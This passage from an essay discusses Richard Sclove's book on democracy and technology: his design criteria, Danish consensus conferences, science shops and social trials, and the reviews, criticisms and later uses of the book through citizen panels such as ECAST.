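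Sclove reasoned that people can talk all evening with friends in New Zealand, but they share roads, schools and a water supply with the family next door. In another passage that Elon University preserves, he wrote that our bodies "always remain locally situated." He worried that people would grow indifferent to their physical neighbors, and thought this had already happened in Silicon Valley. Silicon Valley is a weak example because it also had many newcomers, long working hours and suburbs built around the car, any of which could have kept neighbors apart.

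Criterion B applies to working from home. Sclove accepted that it could save people a drive and give them more time with their families if they chose it. He feared that companies would require it to save on office space, as he told NETFUTURE, and that employees would then work alone while their managers monitored them from a distance. The equipment could be identical in both cases, so whether working from home meets the criterion would depend on who decided and on what terms.

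According to Scott London's review of the book, excerpted by Elon University, Sclove warned that electronic town meetings sacrifice intimacy and make it easier for elites to manipulate the public, though he saw some promise in electronic public spaces. He was also unimpressed by the idea of everyone voting online. He told NETFUTURE that one vote among 250 million would not count for much beside the usual corporate donations and lobbyists.

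Sclove described his own design to NETFUTURE, a "communiversity," using a word coined by Scott Bernstein, who ran the Center for Neighborhood Technology in Chicago. Every neighborhood would have a center where people could work remotely alongside others, share office machines and use a fast network connection. It might offer classes or live music in the evening. Towns would have to relax zoning laws that separate homes from businesses, and might need to offer tax incentives. Such a center would use the same network as a computer in a spare bedroom but do better on criteria A, B and G.

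The criteria can also conflict. In a passage that Elon University quotes, Sclove credited networks with fighting local parochialism and "empowering isolated or marginalized groups." A deaf woman in a small town, for example, might find other deaf people online. Criterion D strongly favors her network, but criterion G is a reason to worry about the evenings she no longer spends with her neighbors, who may be why she went online. Sclove sensibly wanted networks to supplement local life without replacing it, but her evenings are limited and he did not rank the nine criteria.

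E-mail let Sclove reach thousands of activists and officials, and he enjoyed making friends in distant countries until he noticed that most of them were white, male, professional and about forty, like him. It had done little to help him understand people who were different, and he considered such understanding essential to democracy.

### Who decides what counts as democratic

If citizens are to choose their technologies, it may seem odd for a political theorist to give them nine criteria first. Suppose a well-informed town votes for a technology that fails several of them. Either the criteria override the vote, in which case Sclove, not the citizens, has decided, or the vote stands and the criteria are only advice.

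Sclove anticipated this difficulty. According to the abstract of a later research grant, reproduced on Grantome, the criteria are "contestable" and the public is responsible for refining as well as applying them. The abstract also states that a fair procedure isn't enough, because the resulting technologies should help to sustain democracy. Sclove planned to adapt the scenario workshop, a European method in which a mixed group reads several stories about future daily life. Participants criticize the stories, work out the future they would prefer, identify obstacles and draw up a plan of action. He wanted to add the criteria to this process so that people would debate them while judging many technologies at once.

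That makes the criteria less dictatorial, but some still deserve more authority than others. Some resemble constitutional rights. A majority shouldn't be able to vote away free speech, because the next majority will need it, and for much the same reason it shouldn't be able to adopt a technology that shuts poor people out of politics. Criterion F, local economic self-reliance, is a reasonable position to defend, but democratic debate doesn't depend on it. Plenty of committed democrats favor long-distance trade, and a town that chooses cheap imports over local production can reverse its decision at the next election if some local producers have survived.

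### Panels, science shops and trials

Sclove's favorite institution was the consensus conference, a Danish procedure in which a panel of lay citizens questions experts on a technology and publishes its conclusions. The Danish Board of Technology, a government agency, chose a controversial subject that parliament would soon debate and recruited about fifteen people with no expertise or financial stake in it. As Sclove described the process to NETFUTURE, the panelists spent two weekends learning the background and then questioned experts and interest groups at a four-day public forum. They deliberated for a day without the experts and announced their judgment at a national press conference.

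According to Sclove, a panel that met in 1993 to consider genetic engineering in animals decided that it would be "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. Denmark had held twelve conferences by 1996. Sclove told Democracy Now! that they had led to strict limits on genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and to a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. He didn't say how parliament would have voted without the panels, so it is hard to know how much credit they deserve.

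A panel of fifteen people also falls far short of Barber's strong democracy, in which citizens take part continually. Most Danes could only follow the conference in the news or at a local debate. Whoever picked the subject and the witnesses had some of an Amish bishop's influence over his district's agenda, though the Board tried to limit this with a steering committee of people from different sides. Sclove cited surveys in which Danes knew more about these subjects than people in other countries. That is encouraging, but Danes may have been better informed for other reasons.

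Citizens who want to challenge a company or a government agency often need research of their own. Sclove looked to the Dutch "science shops" for a way to provide it. These university centers answered questions from community groups, unions and local governments. He told NETFUTURE in 1996 that the Netherlands had 50 science shops, which handled about 2,500 questions a year. Undergraduates took the easy questions for course credit, and harder ones could become doctoral theses. The centers had investigated pollution, workplace safety and why Amsterdam teenagers wouldn't talk to social workers. About 60 percent of the studies used methods from the social sciences and humanities.

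Sclove calculated that the United States would have needed about 42,000 studies a year to match the Dutch. He hoped that a network of such centers would eventually provide an alternative to the national laboratories, which cost $25 billion a year. His figures show that many groups had questions and that universities could answer them cheaply, but not how often an answer changed what a company or a council did.

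Sclove's other two proposals would apply before a technology became widespread. Congress already required environmental impact statements for federal projects, and he wanted social and political impact statements as well. University researchers would help organize them, and boards of citizens would advise. A city might have learned from such a statement that a freeway would cut a neighborhood in half. The statement would probably not have covered the combined effect of cars, air conditioning and television, because nobody was proposing all three at once.

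Sclove suggested social trials where consequences were hard to predict. Several towns might each receive a different package of electronic services, and researchers would compare the results. Companies already ran market trials before investing tens of billions of dollars in a telecommunications system, so an independent study of the social effects would add little to the cost. His *Chronicle* essay and his Democracy Now! interview call the trials voluntary, but his *Washington Post* essay proposes that the federal government mandate them.

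Trials suit some questions better than others. A one-year trial might show whether people with a new service go out less in the evening, but it would be too short to show whether downtown shops eventually close. Shops in a trial town might also survive only because customers still came from surrounding towns. The Amish can run a trial for years and then reject the technology, whereas a telephone company that has wired a whole region is much less likely to remove the wires.

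Sclove expected foundations to fund some of this at first. Later, a modest tax on federal research spending could support the community centers and pay citizens for their time. He noted that the Human Genome Project already set aside 3 percent of its budget to study its social implications. The same share of all federal research and development spending, which he put at $72 billion a year, would have been about $2.2 billion, roughly a hundred times what Congress had been spending on the Office of Technology Assessment.

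The book also makes the much larger demand, quoted by Doughty, that big corporations and government bureaucracies should at least become federations of "quasi-autonomous, democratic divisions and subsidiaries." Denmark's panels did not require this, and a reader could support all of Sclove's procedures for judging technology while rejecting his plan for the corporation.

When Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! asked Sclove how likely social trials were, he answered, "Politically, not probable." He thought they would happen only if activists built a popular movement to demand them. But he admitted to NETFUTURE that people join movements over harms they have already felt. Companies would have built the internet by the time most people felt its effects.

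## Reviews, objections and later use, 1995 to 2026

The book's first prominent admirers were scholars, although Sclove thought his program needed a popular movement. According to CSPO, the American Political Science Association gave the book the 1996 Don K. Price Award as "the year's best book on science, technology and politics."

### A friendly reception

Most reviewers liked the book, though they differed over how new it was. Arthur Shostak, a sociologist at Drexel University, called it "highly original" in a 1996 review for *The Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*. Keith Jones, in *The Journal of Urban Technology*, thought its great value lay in organizing "familiar thoughts into a coherent philosophical structure." The online bookseller Fishpond reprints both remarks. Both reviewers have a point, since Sclove took much of the politics from Winner and Barber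 but added the design criteria and the long argument with economists.

Jones suggested building a spreadsheet from Sclove's ideas to rate political proposals such as Newt Gingrich's "Contract with America" and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Sclove never ranked his criteria, which would have made it hard to weight them in a spreadsheet.

Fishpond has extracts from two more academic reviews. David Hakken, writing in *Science as Culture*, admired Sclove's "generally fair-minded search for common ground" among activists, social thinkers and academics. In the *Canadian Philosophical Review*, Thomas Hilde of Texas A&M University called the book a plea for renewed activism and recommended it to policy makers as well as activists. Publishers choose extracts that praise a book, so these are poor evidence of what the reviewers disliked.

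Westhues compared the book to *Small Is Beautiful*, E. F. Schumacher's case for small-scale economics, because Sclove also wanted decentralized power and respect for limits. He reviewed it together with *The Quickening of America* by Frances Moore Lappé and Paul Martin Du Bois, who had praised Sclove's book on its back cover. Westhues found the format of Sclove's book conventional and preferred the design of the other, which had wide margins for notes, questions for the reader and contact details for more than a hundred citizens' groups.

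In the mid-1960s Doughty had heard the Canadian philosopher George Grant say that democracy was not "compatible with vast technological empires," and the claim had worried him ever since. He liked Sclove's modest answer, which relied on working examples such as networks of small manufacturers in northern Italy. He also approved of Sclove's caution about big companies. Some were handing decisions down to smaller units, but Sclove did not take this as a sign that they were becoming more democratic.

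### Foltz's complaints

In *Increasing Public Participation in Science and Technology Policy*, Foltz called the book the best argument yet for taking control of technology back from experts, but he also made the sharpest criticism of it. He thought Sclove made a brilliant case for local community and then spoiled it with "a vast plan" for national governments and international business. Foltz wanted him to stay at the local level, where participation matters, and let the "misguided internationalists carry on as they were."

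Sclove would have had to give up a good deal to follow this advice. Ibieca's farmers mechanized partly because of policies made in Madrid, and Congress paid for the highways that cut through American cities. Even a well-run town meeting can't settle such things, so limiting citizens to what their own town controls leaves them without a say over many of the technologies that change it most.

Foltz also objected that Sclove designed a structure for democracy, when any structure should grow out of participation. That sounds right in principle, but someone has to call the first meeting and decide whom to invite. Foltz himself devised a scheme that combined proposals by three other scholars. He concluded that the easiest way to increase participation in science was to involve public interest groups more.

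Foltz's remaining complaint is harder to answer. He thought Sclove had offered one possible way to change a passive society but had not explained how to persuade people that participating was in their interest. Sclove largely concedes this when he says that people join movements over harms they have already felt.

### Time and knowledge

Even willing citizens may be too busy to study technology, or may not understand it. The Danish procedure deals fairly well with the lack of time. A panel's fifteen members each spent about eight days on it, or 120 days in all, which is very little for a country deciding about genetic engineering.

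Local projects can demand much more. Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, cite a Canadian case in which experts and people living near a proposed nuclear waste store spent fourteen years learning from one another before the community consented. They warn that asking too much of a community may be as bad as asking too little. They suggest that a few dedicated residents carry ideas back and forth between designers and larger groups. This saves time but brings back representatives, whom the other residents must trust.

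Sclove applied the objection about knowledge to technical experts. He reasoned that if the most important thing to know about a technology is how it affects democracy, then most of these experts are themselves technologically illiterate. *Technology Literacy*, a chapter of *Fool's Gold*, a report critical of computers in elementary schools, quotes the passage.

Sclove's argument is clever and partly right. An engineer's training covers how an air conditioner works, not what it does to a street, and the people on the street may notice its effects first. But they notice only after the machines arrive, so they have no such advantage when they judge a proposal for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The argument shows that experts shouldn't decide alone, but not that citizens could manage without them. Denmark's panels didn't try to do without experts and spent days questioning them.

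Research on energy projects also suggests that people can understand a technology and still oppose it, contrary to the common belief that opposition comes from a lack of understanding. Verma and colleagues reviewed studies in which opponents worried about noise, spoiled views, property values and health, or distrusted the companies involved. Teaching opponents more science would not remove most of these concerns.

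### When the neighbors are wrong

Local residents may also be selfish. If every town refuses wind turbines to protect its view, people elsewhere keep breathing smoke from coal plants. Local majorities can do worse, such as keeping out people they dislike.

Verma and colleagues suggest that when a community turns down a kind of power plant, it may help to see the choice as healthy diversification. That works as long as somebody else accepts the plant. Sclove has a better reply because his criteria protect outsiders and disadvantaged residents, and he wanted democratic politics at the national level as well as in towns. His reply therefore depends most on the national chapters that Foltz wished he had left out. Those chapters don't remove the difficulty, since a national majority can still put a waste dump in a small town with few votes.

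### Steamboats and the case for trial and error

Another worry is that collective choice would stop the experiments that produce good technologies. In *The Future & Its Enemies*, the writer Virginia Postrel (1998) argued more generally that progress comes from "unplanned, open-ended trial and error" and that people who want to settle outcomes in advance get in its way. She included critics of Wal-Mart, the Internet and suburban sprawl among these people. Sclove had complained about all three, so he seems to be one of them.

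The history of Minitel, the French network, supports her. Feenberg explains in *Democratic Rationalization* that the telephone company meant to give subscribers access to databases, but many used their terminals mainly to chat anonymously with strangers, in search of company or sex. The company's engineers had not intended this, and a citizen panel would probably not have predicted it. A panel that judged the system by its official purpose would have judged something that hardly resembled what people came to use.

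Trial and error can take a long time to correct a deadly mistake. American steamboat boilers often blew up in the early nineteenth century. After several terrible accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to make boilers safer. In 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress a detailed report, but boilermakers and shipowners resisted regulation, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. By then, Feenberg writes, accidents had killed 5,000 people. Passenger numbers had kept growing, which the owners took as a sign of confidence. Once the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply.

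Steamboat passengers needed to travel, and buying a ticket gave them no way to ask for a thicker boiler wall. Ticket sales showed that they preferred a dangerous steamboat to none, but not that they were content with the danger.

Postrel could accept a boiler code, since she wanted enterprise to operate under predictable rules. She would object to rules that restrict a product because of what it might do to community life. The boiler example doesn't help Sclove much in defending such rules, because an explosion is obvious and its victims can be counted, whereas people may disagree over whether their street has become less friendly, let alone why. Congress also relied on a report by experts and did not convene a panel of passengers.

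Sclove had proposed social trials of his own, so he was less hostile to experiment than this debate suggests. He disagreed with Postrel about who should judge the results, because he didn't think customers' purchases were enough.

### Feenberg's different route

Within STS, Feenberg's views are probably the closest to Sclove's. Both wanted the public to have a say in technology, but they expected this to happen in different ways.

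Feenberg gives a fuller account of how politics shapes the design of technology. Engineers usually have several workable solutions to a problem, so technical considerations alone can't decide among them. Early bicycles, for instance, came in two kinds, a fast one with a high front wheel for sportsmen and a safer one with equal wheels for getting around. Both sold for years before the safer design won. Because later improvements all went into that design, the high-wheeler now looks like a crude early version of the modern bicycle, although it met a different need. Feenberg calls the social standards that become part of a technology's ordinary specifications its "technical code." For example, the thickness of a boiler wall now seems purely technical because people have forgotten the long fight over it.

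Feenberg expected much of the pressure for change to come from people the original designers had left out. AIDS patients won changes in how researchers ran drug trials, and disabled people won ramps. Sclove welcomed such victories but wanted regular procedures that would start earlier. Feenberg's approach has had more successes, because people can protest without permission. But it does little for those who haven't noticed how a technology is harming them, who were the people Sclove was most concerned about.

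Feenberg and Sclove also treated efficiency differently. Feenberg argued that a good design can often serve new values without a lasting loss of efficiency. For example, British factory owners predicted ruin in 1844 if Parliament restricted child labor, but industry adapted. Sclove was readier to say that democracy should come first even if some efficiency is lost. His position is safer, because child labor and boilers are cases in which regulation worked out well, and useful inventions that a rule prevented are much harder to find.

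Sclove's nine criteria are at least an attempt at a standard that Gerald Doppelt found missing in Feenberg's work. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, Doppelt pointed out that some popular challenges to technology are reactionary, and that Feenberg had no clear way to tell which ones advance democracy. He didn't think Minitel's chatting subscribers had democratized anything, because he saw them as customers who wanted a different product, which the system's operators then built and profited from.

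Doppelt's other objection applies to both men. Engineers in a private company make decisions partly because they are experts and partly because they act for the owners, and many people think owners are entitled to design their product as they please. Showing that a different design was possible doesn't take away that right. Doppelt suggested studying how reformers had once persuaded people that child labor and factory pollution violated basic rights. Sclove's claim about the basic circumstances of people's lives is an argument of this type, although an owner may reply that property is one of those circumstances.

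STS scholars also grew more curious about the consensus conference, Sclove's favorite procedure. By 1999 Japan had held one on gene therapy. Sheila Jasanoff, who had reviewed Sclove's book for the *American Political Science Review* in 1996, asked some years later in *Review of Acting in an Uncertain World* what such conferences were for and whether consensus was an end in itself. The question is a fair one to put to Sclove, because a panel that has to agree may leave out the points on which its members differ most, and a parliament may need to hear about those points.

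### In the classroom

Several academics saw the book as a text for students. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan said she looked forward to using it with undergraduates and in adult education, and the journal *Science, Technology and Society* described it as suitable for many STS courses, according to Fishpond. D. L. Feldman of the University of Tennessee recommended it for students new to these ideas. These comments don't show how many courses adopted it. Sclove also contributed to *Science Technology and Democracy*, a SUNY Press collection edited by the sociologist Daniel Lee Kleinman.

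*Technology Literacy* applies Sclove's argument to schools. It distinguishes between learning how to use a tool, learning how it works, and learning to think critically about designing and using technology. Schools mostly teach the first, although today's software will be obsolete before a first-grader graduates. The chapter uses Sclove to argue that critical thinking matters most, since students will be citizens who help decide about technology. It recommends that every high school student learn the history of technology as a social force.

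Sclove's argument about citizenship supports that recommendation well. It has little to do with the chapter's advice to keep computers out of early childhood, which depends on claims about how young children develop.

Elon University's database of predictions about the internet also uses the book. It lists Sclove as a "Futurist/Consultant" and records as a prediction his view that society needs new procedures for public participation. This was a recommendation, and Sclove argued in much of the book that nobody should treat the future as something to forecast and then accept.

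### From the book to citizen panels in America

After 1995, Sclove tried to put his proposals into practice. According to CSPO, he initiated the first American version of a Danish consensus conference in 1997 and the first American scenario workshop in 2002. In 2009 he helped organize World Wide Views on Global Warming, which put questions about climate policy to citizens in many countries.

In 2010 the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars published Sclove's report *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, which he wrote to support the launch of the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) network. CSPO and the Museum of Science in Boston have led the network. Organizers first frame the problem with help from focus groups and interested parties, then citizens deliberate, and the organizers pass the results to decision makers. ECAST's topics have included driverless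 cars, human gene editing and defending the planet from asteroids. Like Denmark's panels, ECAST's are advisory, so officials can ignore them.

Foltz and the chapter in *Fool's Gold* drew on Sclove's book for its argument about democracy, whereas Verma and colleagues cite only the 2010 report, as a source on the start of ECAST. Their work descends from Sclove's practical proposals, but it doesn't show that fusion researchers in 2026 were reading his political theory. The book's clearest recent link is to artificial intelligence. Beth Simone Noveck interviewed Sclove about the book 25 years after its publication, and the introduction credits him with calling for public attention to new technology long before the debate over AI ethics.

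Verma and colleagues, who include nuclear engineers, point out that the builders of the Shippingport nuclear plant, which opened in 1957, did not consult the community. They want fusion developers to consult people earlier, while the design can still change. In 2023 they began holding focus groups that adapted part of ECAST's first stage, and they paid the participants. They concede that researchers still designed nearly all of their projects and invited the public in. As an alternative, they imagine communities using their own money to hire the experts and set the terms.
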